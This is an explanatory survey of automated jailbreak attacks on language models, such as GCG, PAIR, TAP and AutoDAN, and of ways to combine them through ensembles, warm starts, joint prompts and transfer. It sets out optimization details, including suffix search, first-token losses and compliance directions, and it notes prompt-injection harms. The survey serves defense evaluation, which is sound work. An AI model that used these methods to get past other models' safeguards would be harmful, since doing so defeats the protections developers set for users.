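# Combining automated red-teaming attacks, and what single-attack tests of AI defenses miss

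## What is automated red-teaming, and what does it mean to combine attacks?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before malicious attackers do. With language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a red-teamer looks for inputs that make the model do something its developer trained it not to do, such as explaining how to build a weapon. People first did this by hand, which is slow and misses some weaknesses. Automated red-teaming uses software to search for these inputs, and can generate and score thousands of them for a single harmful request.

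Every such test has a target model, a set of behaviors, an attack and a judge. The target model is the language model under attack, along with any defenses around it. A behavior is one harmful request or forbidden action. AdvBench, a widely used set introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has 500 harmful instructions. The attack produces a prompt, the target model replies, and the judge (a model, a classifier or a person) decides whether the reply counts as a success. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's reply to P. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviors, or of attempts, for which the judge counts the attack as a success.

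An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge, which decides whether each reply counts as a success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used an early, crude judge that counted any reply as a success if it contained none of a list of stock apologies and refusals, so a harmless ramble could count as a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. A similar phrase-list judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless cases. GPT-4 agreed 88% of the time and wrongly flagged 16%. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47% of the real successes. Chao and colleagues still used Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount successes rather than overcount them.

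The budget is what an attack may use per behavior, measured in queries to the target, optimization steps or computation. Access to the target matters just as much. A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. Some interfaces also reveal the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment). Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this gray-box access in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies.

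Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorized emails among the possible harms. The same search algorithms often work for both kinds of attack.

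### The basic attack families

Most of the well-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. The models they first broke (Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4) are now out of date, so the success rates below are historical. The algorithms are still in use. Hong and colleagues, who cite work as recent as May 2026, include GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN among the 20 attacks they run on newer models.

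Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, is the standard suffix attack: it leaves the harmful request intact and searches for a string of tokens to append to it. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023. The search needs a number to push down, and "how harmful is the reply?" is hard to compute, so GCG uses a stand-in. It fixes an affirmative opening for the reply, one that agrees to the request and restates it, and measures how improbable that opening is:

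$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{*}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{*}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $x^{*}$ is the desired opening, which is $H$ tokens long. The loss is about 0.7 if the model would produce the opening with probability one half, and about 6.9 if the probability is one in a thousand. The assumption is that a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to comply.

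At each step, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most at each position in the suffix, and keeps the best 256 per position. Because the estimate is only a linear approximation, the algorithm then draws 512 random candidates from these lists, each with one token swapped, runs the target on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. The usual run optimizes a 20-token suffix for 500 steps, which takes 256,000 evaluations for one behavior.

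A suffix with low loss can still fail. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found low-loss suffixes that failed because the first token of the opening remained improbable, so the model started with a refusal and kept refusing. When they used the same optimizer but tested every candidate that GCG had generated along the way, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 20% to 77% over 30 behaviors.

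ASR figures like that 20% are hard to compare across papers. Zou and colleagues reported 56% for GCG with one suffix per behavior against the same Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Chao and colleagues reported 2%. The behaviors, judges and other settings differed. Hong and colleagues sensibly conclude that an ASR describes a whole configuration of model, attack, defense, behaviors and judge, rather than the attack alone.

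Random search needs the model's token probabilities but not its gradients or weights. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses a version that starts with a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighboring tokens at a random position, and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. The algorithm tries up to 10,000 changes, with up to ten restarts.

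A third family of attacks uses a second language model to write prompts in ordinary prose instead of swapping tokens. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, an attacker model drafts a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker model uses the whole exchange to draft a better prompt. By default, PAIR runs this loop in 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each, so it makes at most 90 queries per behavior, compared with GCG's 256,000. On Vicuna-13B, PAIR reached 88% ASR and GCG reached 56%, but on Llama 2 they reached only 4% and 2%.

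TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) turns PAIR's single line of drafts into a tree. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) had the attacker model write several variations per round. An evaluator model discarded the unpromising ones before they reached the target and kept the best scorers for the next round. When they removed only branching, ASR on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When they removed only pruning, ASR stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack used nearly twice as many queries.

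*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to search for jailbreak prompts. It starts with a jailbreak prompt written by a person and has a language model rewrite it into a varied population. Each prompt's fitness score is the GCG loss with the sign flipped. The highest-scoring prompts carry over unchanged, others swap sentences with one another (crossover), and a language model rephrases some of the resulting prompts (mutation). A further layer of search swaps individual words; without it, the loss stalled. The final prompts read as normal text, unlike GCG's gibberish. *CRaFT* (2026) still uses AutoDAN as a baseline, with a population of 16 over 100 steps.

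All of these methods start a new search for each behavior, or at best for each batch. A learned generator is a model trained in advance to write attacks directly, so each new attack takes seconds. Liao and Sun trained theirs on suffixes that GCG had found, and it produces 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. *AdvPrompter*, by Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), presents a generator that writes readable suffixes in one to two seconds, compared with the 20 minutes to several hours they report for earlier methods. They train the generator by alternating between searching for good suffixes and fine-tuning on the results.

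In reinforcement learning, an attacker language model proposes attacks, each attack earns a score based on the target's behavior, and training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. Paulus and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024 but could not train an effective attacker with it. By 2025, Nasr and colleagues were using reinforcement learning as one of their main tools. They considered gradient methods for language models unreliable and generally recommended attacks that work directly on text.

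A large group of human attackers also combines attacks, because its members try different ideas. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the participants succeeded in every case, while an automated search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it.

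### What the attacks are up against

A safeguard is one defensive component, and a developer can use several together. Protective prompts add text to the target's input, for example to mark off untrusted material or repeat the user's task after it. Training against attacks fine-tunes the target on known or newly generated attacks so that it learns to resist them. Filters check the target's input or output. The simplest is a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. It catches gibberish suffixes but not AutoDAN's prose. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Some newer defenses add a secret test instruction and check whether the incoming text disrupts it, and others monitor the target's internal activations. Safeguards can also make a model less useful. Hong and colleagues found that a simple output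 filter cut ASR substantially but also hurt the model's answers to harmless open-ended questions.

Developers can test such a defense in two broad ways. They can run a static attack set, which is a fixed list of attack prompts reused unchanged against every defense, or an adaptive attack, which is redesigned or re-optimized against the particular defense it faces. Running GCG with its default settings falls between the two, because it runs a new search but nobody has adjusted the method to the defense. The choice can greatly affect the results. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defenses, most of which had near-zero ASRs in the original reports.

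### Five ways to combine attacks

In an attack ensemble, the tester runs several attacks separately and counts a behavior as broken if any of them succeeds. The attacks don't interact, so the ensemble outperforms its best single attack only when other attacks break behaviors that one misses.

A warm start begins the search from the result of an earlier attack instead of from a neutral string. In a method Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer, random search first finds a suffix that works for an easy request, then uses that suffix as the starting point for harder ones. The two attacks can also be of different kinds. AutoDAN generates its initial population from a human-written prompt, and Paulus and colleagues point out that a trained generator can speed up GCG.

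A joint attack combines two or more methods in one prompt, which may work even if each method would fail alone. For example, the main attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues places a hand-designed template around the request and adds a suffix found by automated search at the end.

A joint attack merges several attacks into one input, while an ensemble tries them in turn, and the two can have opposite effects on the attack success rate (ASR). In an early result, Zou and colleagues tested three GCG suffixes on GPT-4, and the best single suffix they reported reached 34.5% ASR. Joining all three into one long suffix lowered the ASR to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Trying the three suffixes and the long one in turn succeeded 46.9% of the time.

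An attack transfers when it is developed on one model and also works on another. GCG needs gradients, which an attacker cannot compute for closed models because companies do not release their weights. The attacker can instead optimize on open models and send the result to the closed one. This alone is still a single attack. It becomes a combination when the attacker optimizes on several open models together, as Zou and colleagues did by adding up the losses of two to four models, or uses the transferred attack as the starting point for a new search.

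The last form is automatic choice or redesign, in which a planner or an AI agent selects among attack methods or takes them apart to build new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents started with a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and their results, then wrote, tested and revised their own. One of the best was a hybrid of two earlier methods, and most of the progress came from recombining existing parts and tuning their settings. Unlike the attacker model in PAIR, which writes the attack prompt itself, these agents write the algorithm that searches for the prompt.

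Suppose a developer tests a defense against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN one at a time, and each breaks 10 behaviors out of 100. Ignoring chance variation between runs, the three attacks run side by side would break at least 10 behaviors (if all three succeed on the same ones) and at most 30 (if there is no overlap). The developer can't tell from the single-attack scores where in that range the total falls. For warm starts and joint attacks, the scores don't give a range at all, since either might break behaviors that every attack failed on alone, and a joint attack might also do worse than its parts. Combinations also usually use more computation, and a single attack given the same amount might have done as well. It is therefore unclear whether a defense that survives single attacks would survive a combination and, if it would not, how much of the damage would come from combining the attacks and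 how much from the extra computation.

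## How much does running several attacks side by side add?

The answer depends on which behaviors each attack breaks. Let $s_k(i)$ be 1 if attack $k$ breaks behavior $i$, and 0 if it fails. With $N$ behaviors and $K$ attacks, the success rate of the ensemble is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ensemble}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{k=1,\dots,K} s_k(i)$$

The maximum is 1 if any attack succeeds, so the average is the share of behaviors that at least one attack breaks.

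In a hypothetical test of ten behaviors, attack A breaks numbers 1 to 5, B breaks 1 to 4, and C breaks only 6 and 7. Adding B to A gains nothing, because A already breaks everything B does. Adding C, the weakest of the three, raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. In this case, combining the two attacks with the best individual scores works less well than combining the best with the worst.

| Attacks run | Share actually broken | Estimate from separate rates |
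|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 70% |
| A and C | 70% | 60% |
| A, B and C | 70% | 76% |

The last column estimates the combined success rate from the separate success rates alone. It multiplies the failure rates, treating the attacks as independent, so A and B together get 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%. *ASCII Attack* (2026) uses this formula for three jailbreaks on 11 language models and gets 77.0%, 14.4 points above its own attack alone. The example shows that such an estimate can be too high or too low, an error that counting behavior by behavior avoids.

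### AutoAttack

Much of the theory of attack ensembles comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier choose the wrong label. The attacker has to keep the change within a limit, ε, which commonly lets each color value move by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers score a defense by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Against the same defense, a stronger attack produces a lower robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the defense look better than it is.

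The usual test in 2020 was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to two features of PGD. Its step size is fixed, and its standard loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that vanishes when the classifier is very confident. On one defense, they divided the classifier's output scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged but restored the gradient, and PGD worked much better.

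Their ensemble, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients.

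Each of the four attacks did worse than the best of them on at least one defense. The largest gaps in robust accuracy on the same model were 89 points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR attack. The 89-point gap came from a defense that kept 89.5% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against two of the others. On another defense, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack cut robust accuracy to 20%.

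Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose outputs involve no randomness. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Most of the improvement came from one better attack rather than from combining attacks. The DLR attack alone gave a lower figure than the reported one on 45 of the 49 models. In the main results, which cover 46 models, the full AutoAttack ensemble never lowered robust accuracy by more than 2.2 points beyond its best single attack on the same model. The ensemble is mainly useful because a tester facing a new defense doesn't know which of the attacks will fail on it.

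Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

### AutoAE and diminishing returns

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice with an algorithm called AutoAE. They first proved two properties of the ensemble's success rate, $Q$.

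It is monotone, which means that adding an attack never lowers it. It is also submodular, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. If $E$ is an ensemble, $F$ is a further set of attacks and $a$ is a new attack, then

$$Q(E \cup F \cup \{a\}) - Q(E \cup F)\ \le\ Q(E \cup \{a\}) - Q(E)$$

In words, $a$ adds no more to the larger ensemble than it would have added to the smaller one.

We can prove both properties one image at a time. Monotonicity holds because adding a number to a list can't lower its maximum. For submodularity, $a$ contributes on an image only if it breaks that image and no attack already in the ensemble does. If no attack in the larger ensemble breaks the image, none in the smaller one does either. So $a$ contributes at least as much to the smaller ensemble as to the larger one on every image, and averaging over the images preserves this inequality.

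AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and a pool of candidate attacks, each of which can run for various numbers of steps. In every round it adds the candidate that would raise the success rate most per step. It stops when no candidate would help or when the next choice would exceed the step limit. The tester can run all the candidates once in advance and record which images each one succeeds on, so the search itself takes little compute.

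The number of steps each attack takes can reverse the choice in the ten-behavior example. If A takes 100 steps while B and C take 10 each, the algorithm picks B first because it breaks four behaviors in 10 steps. It picks C next and A last, since by then A adds only behavior 5. With a limit of 50 steps, it would pick only B and C, which together break 60% of the behaviors.

Finding the best ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The greedy method still has a guarantee. Let $T$ be the total number of steps the greedy method uses, and let $Q^*$ be the best success rate that any ensemble from the pool could reach in $T$ steps. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between $Q^*$ and the greedy ensemble's success rate so far.

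Adding the whole optimal ensemble to the current one would close the gap, because success never falls when attacks are added. That would take $T$ steps and gain at least $\Delta$. By submodularity, the optimal ensemble's members can't gain more together than the sum of what each would gain alone, so at least one of them must gain $\Delta/T$ or more per step. The greedy algorithm picks the best rate available, so a run of $t$ steps leaves a gap of

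$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \le \Delta_{\text{old}}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The gap starts at $Q^*$. After $m$ runs that use up the $T$ steps, it is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m\, Q^*$, which is less than $Q^*/e$. The greedy ensemble therefore reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible success rate. If the best ensemble would break 80% of the images, the greedy one breaks at least 50%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the result is often much closer to the optimum.

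The guarantee covers only the defense and the images used to build the ensemble. To test whether ensembles also work on other defenses, Liu and colleagues built two, on defenses ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, and ran them unchanged on 45 top defenses from RobustBench. The ensembles matched or beat both AutoAttack and a rival method that chains attacks in series on all but one defense. On 29 defenses, they produced a lower robust accuracy than anyone had measured before.

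Most of those records were tiny improvements. The gain was less than 0.1 percentage points on 22 of the 29 defenses, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. AutoAttack had evidently found nearly everything that this kind of attack could find.

In one odd exception, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble specifically for the top-ranked defense and reported 46.3% robust accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the general ensemble. That result needs replication because both ensembles drew on the same pool of attacks, and the general one already contained three of the specialized one's four attacks.

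### Attacks outside the pool

Suppose the tester in the ten-behavior example adds a fourth attack, D, and it breaks no new behaviors. Behaviors 8, 9 and 10 have now survived four attacks, but a fifth could still break them. Submodularity doesn't rule this out. It implies that an attack can't add more to an ensemble than it would break alone, and that number is unknown for an attack nobody has run. The gains also shrink quickly when the pool is full of near-duplicates, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

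AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of at least one defense. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defense, feeds the classifier noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. AutoAttack left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), including AutoAttack's creators, Croce and Hein, cut these figures to about 11% and 14% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

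They found that the step combining the predictions was spoiling the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked the modified classifier, and used the resulting images against the real one. They also averaged the gradients over many random draws to cancel out the noise. None of these techniques was new. Even ordinary PGD with 500 steps outperformed AutoAttack here, with 54.0% and 34.6%, probably because the extra steps helped with the randomness.

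Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that can distinguish a weak attack from a strong defense. The tester retrains the classifier's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The attack from the defense's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. We learn more about an attack from this test than from another small gain from the same pool of attacks.

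### Ensembles across perturbation sizes

AutoAttack gives one robust accuracy at one value of ε, so a defense can rank well at that limit and poorly at a slightly larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build ensembles that cover every perturbation size at once. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, instead of looking for any change within a limit. For each image $x$, they keep the smallest distance that any attack $a$ in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ has found:

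$$d^*(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x)$$

This applies the ensemble rule to distances, taking their minimum instead of the maximum over successes. The attack frontier is the curve that shows the share of images with $d^*(x) > \varepsilon$ for every ε. A single attack or a smaller ensemble gets an optimality score that compares how much it lowers robust accuracy, summed over all values of ε, with how much the whole pool does. A score of 100% means that the curve for that attack or ensemble coincides with the frontier.

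A greedy algorithm allocates the budget, as in AutoAE, but here the budget is counted in forward and backward passes through the classifier. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles on 17 defenses with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes and tested them on 13 others. At the largest budget, their ensembles scored at least as high as AutoAttack on all 13 defenses under one measure of the size of a change, on 12 under another, and on 10 under the limit on individual color values.

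The comparison somewhat favors them, because the frontier comes from their own pool, which doesn't include AutoAttack. When they compared plain robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε, the lead shrank. Under the limit on individual color values, their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 defenses, and AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger on average.

The curves do show that a ranking at a single ε can be fragile. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under one of the measures, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places. Their budgets are also nested, so a larger ensemble continues the smaller one's run and can lower the curve but not raise it. If a new defense looks worse after 4,000 passes than an established one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it and skip the remaining passes.

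Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier still depends on which attacks are in the pool. All of their attacks use gradients, so a defense that makes its gradients unhelpful to attackers could look strong against every one of them.

### From images to language models

The counting rule and the proof of diminishing returns both apply to language models, because neither depends on what the attacks do. The evidence from image classifiers applies less well, because an image attacker has to stay within ε, while a jailbreaker can write almost anything, including a story, a code or a long argument. A pool of attacks that covers those options is much harder to assemble, so a curve that flattens as the last attacks are added is even weaker evidence of safety.

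Randomness also matters more with language models. Liu and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their attacks and tested only defenses without randomness, so running the same attack twice would have added nothing. Many attacks on language models sample their prompts, and many targets sample their replies. A second run of the same attack can therefore succeed by luck on behaviors the first run missed, and some of the gain from combining different attacks comes from making more attempts.

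Language-model researchers have no ensemble as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for image classifiers, so they build their own. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) combined different settings of a single attack on 100 behaviors from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They ran PAIR with each of its three attacker-model instruction templates, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeals to authority. They also tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a letter-substitution code by example and then sends the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code changes and how many examples the target sees.

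| Attack and target | Settings combined | Best single setting | At least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 43% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 100% |

These gains of 18 to 33 points are far larger than AutoAttack's maximum gain of 2.2 points over its best member, but the targets are small, weakly defended models. If success with one template had no bearing on success with another, the separate PAIR success rates would combine to 93% on Mistral-7B and 96% on Qwen3-0.6B, slightly above the actual results. The PAIR gains may come from templates suiting different behaviors, or simply from having more attempts. Running the best template three times would help to distinguish these explanations.

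The bijection results on Mistral-7B show diminishing returns. The six settings that use a single teaching example together break 96% of the behaviors, and the other 30 settings add only four percentage points. The best single setting breaks 81%, but it changes no letters, so the request is sent in plain text after the teaching example. Its success is probably due more to the target's weakness than to the code.

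### A synthetic red-teamer

Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) built the largest ensemble here for a different purpose. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, they examined whether a test that needs little compute could predict the result of one that needs much more. For the larger test, they simulated a determined attacker with six methods: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, the trained suffix generator AmpleGCG, a faster suffix search called BEAST, and a set of jailbreak templates written by people. They also tried the intermediate prompts that each search produced. They ran 727 prompts for every behavior and counted the behavior as broken if any one of them worked.

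They ran this ensemble on 33 open models and 300 behaviors, making more than seven million attempts. Each behavior took about 29 minutes on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip, so each model took roughly 144 hours.

With so many attempts, even rare mistakes by the judge can produce many false successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts as $1-(1-f)^K$, where $f$ is the judge's false positive rate, if the errors are independent. With 727 attempts, a rate of 0.1% would produce a false success on about half of the behaviors for which the model had actually resisted every attempt. Beyer and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a success only if two separate classifiers flagged the reply as harmful.

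They compared the ensemble with three quick tests. Direct prompting sends the harmful request once, with no attack. Prefilling starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening and lets the model continue. An embedding-space attack uses gradients to alter the numerical vectors that represent the input tokens, which requires access to the model's internals. The first two take about a second per behavior, and the third takes about five.

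Surprisingly, direct prompting came closest to ranking models as the ensemble did. Across six model families, its Spearman rank correlation with the ensemble was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Its Kendall's τ was 0.83, which means that it put roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order as the ensemble. Models that occasionally comply with a plain request tend to be the ones that attacks can often break.

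Direct prompting was much worse at predicting the ensemble's success rate. Its own rate was usually below 5%, except on models that the ensemble broke almost completely, so the relationship between the two rates was far from linear. Beyer and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.87 as a headline result, but direct prompting's correlation was much lower in the comparison across families. Direct prompting also needed at least 50 behaviors to rank models well. With fewer, its success rate was exactly zero on many of the stronger models, and Beyer and colleagues expect the number needed to grow as models become more robust.

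A developer could use direct prompting to choose which of several training checkpoints to put through the full 144-hour test. Replacing the full test with direct prompting would be risky. The correlations come from small models released by early 2025, and a defense that blocks every plain request would get a perfect score of zero even if it could stop none of the six attacks.

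## How does one attack give another a head start?

A suffix of 20 tokens, with about 32,000 possible tokens at each position, can take roughly 10⁹⁰ forms. GCG and random search test a tiny fraction of these and move in small steps, so the starting point strongly affects where they end up.

A search can also get stuck. Suppose a suffix has only two positions, each of which can hold token A or token B:

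| Suffix | Loss |
|---|---|
| AA | 2 |
| AB | 4 |
| BA | 4 |
| BB | 1 |

A search that starts at AA and accepts only improvements stops immediately, because both single swaps raise the loss. AA is a local optimum, meaning its loss is lower than its neighbors' but not the lowest overall. A search that starts at AB has a higher loss at first but can reach BB, the best suffix, in one swap. Real searches have far more local optima.

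A warm start can make a search faster, make it succeed on more behaviors, or both. A step limit can make the first effect look like the second. If every search stops after 500 steps, one that would have succeeded at step 700 counts as a failure. A warm start that lets it succeed at step 200 raises the measured ASR, even though it has only saved time. To show that a warm start finds attacks that a cold start (one from a neutral string) would never find, a tester has to run both until extra steps produce no new successes.

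### Starting with easy requests

In self-transfer, random search starts on a hard request with a suffix that worked on an easy one. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. They added one component at a time to their hand-written template:

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
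| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | – | 12% |

On Llama-2-7B, self-transfer doubled the success rate. The searches that started from scratch had a large budget, so those that failed were probably stuck rather than a few steps short. On Llama-3-8B, random search already succeeded on every behavior, so self-transfer could only save time.

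Self-transfer barely helped against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. The model had learned to refuse requests followed by an adversarial suffix, so a better suffix made little difference. Andriushchenko and colleagues then changed the prompt itself to include an example of unsafe behavior for the model to imitate. The new prompt reached a 90% success rate without any search, and random search raised that to 100%.

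Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to GCG. They first noticed that GCG's loss fell quickly for requests about fraud and slowly for requests about pornography. They therefore picked a fraud request at random, found a suffix for it, and started all the other searches from that suffix. Their full attack, I-GCG, also swaps several tokens per step and changes the reply opening that the search aims for, so that the model describes its own output as harmful. They tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B with 50 AdvBench requests:

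| Change to GCG | ASR | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 510 |
| Warm start | 68% | 64 |
| Several swaps per step | 72% | 418 |
| New reply opening | 82% | 955 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

The warm start cut the number of iterations by a factor of eight. Its effect on the attack success rate is less certain, since the 14-point gain is only seven requests out of 50. The other two changes raised the success rate more, but neither cut iterations by nearly as much, and the new reply opening almost doubled them.

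Some of the warm start's benefit may also come from the other two changes. Jia and colleagues describe using the full I-GCG attack to find the fraud suffix. If they did the same for this experiment, the searches in the "warm start" row began with a suffix that a stronger optimizer had produced.

Only comparisons within the table mean much, because results for the GCG baseline vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates on AdvBench for Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%.

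### Solving the first token first

GCG gives equal weight to every token in the opening of the desired reply, but the first token is the hardest to obtain. This explains why Liao and Sun found attacks that failed despite low loss. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a two-stage attack called DeGCG.

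The first stage ignores the rest of the opening and minimizes the loss on the first token alone, summed over a set of requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} = -\sum_{j} \log p\left(t^{(j)}_{n+1} \mid t^{(j)}_{1:n}\right)$$

Here $t^{(j)}_{1:n}$ is request $j$ with the suffix attached, and $t^{(j)}_{n+1}$ is the first token of the reply. The same agreeing first word can work for every request, so this stage produces a general-purpose suffix. The second stage starts from that suffix and runs ordinary GCG on the whole opening of the reply. The two stages can use the same model, different models or different sets of requests.

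In this experiment, both stages together had 500 steps, the same as plain GCG, so the total includes the steps used to find the starting suffix. On HarmBench requests that the search had not used, the success rate against Llama-2 doubled from 19.5% to 39.0% when both stages ran on Llama-2 itself. Starting suffixes from three other models also raised the rate, to between 25.2% and 29.6%.

The gain depended on the target. Liu, Xie and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of four models, and 13 beat plain GCG on the held-out requests. The other three all had Mistral as the target. Plain GCG succeeded on 84.4% of the requests there, compared with 78.6% when the attack started from the model OpenChat. When GCG already breaks a target easily, the steps used to find a starting point may be wasted.

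When both stages run on the same model and requests, DeGCG is essentially one search that works on an easier goal before a harder one, rather than a combination of two attacks. Its success on Llama-2 suggests that some of the benefit of a warm start comes from getting past the initial refusal, which a search can do without reusing anything from an earlier attack.

### What good starting points have in common

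A suffix that works for a fraud request has no obvious connection to a request about weapons. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, looked for one in the model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. We can treat each layer's list as a point in space. Earlier researchers had found that the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction in that space associated with refusal.

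LeVi and colleagues measured the corresponding direction for an attack. At each layer $l$, they took the average activation with the attack attached and subtracted the average without it:

$$\Delta a^{l} = \operatorname{mean}\left(A^{l}_{\text{jail}}\right) - \operatorname{mean}\left(A^{l}_{\text{base}}\right)$$

LeVi and colleagues measured the direction in which an attack moves the model's activations at the last token of the instruction, averaged over the layers. They ran GCG on Llama-2 with HarmBench requests and compared these directions as the search progressed. Attacks on different requests moved the activations in very similar directions, and so did suffixes that served as warm starts. As the searches went on, these directions pointed further away from refusal. They call the shared direction a compliance direction. If they are right, a good starting suffix has already moved the new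 request part of the way toward compliance.

They used this finding to replace the hand-picked starting suffix with an automatic choice:

1. Group a set of training requests by similarity.
2. Find one suffix for each group that works across its requests.
3. When a new request arrives, attach each stored suffix to it in turn and measure the loss.
4. Start the new search from the suffix with the lowest loss.

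Step 3 needs only one pass through the model for each stored suffix, which takes little computation compared with the search that follows. LeVi and colleagues tested several attacks and models, and report higher success rates and less computation than with standard starting points.

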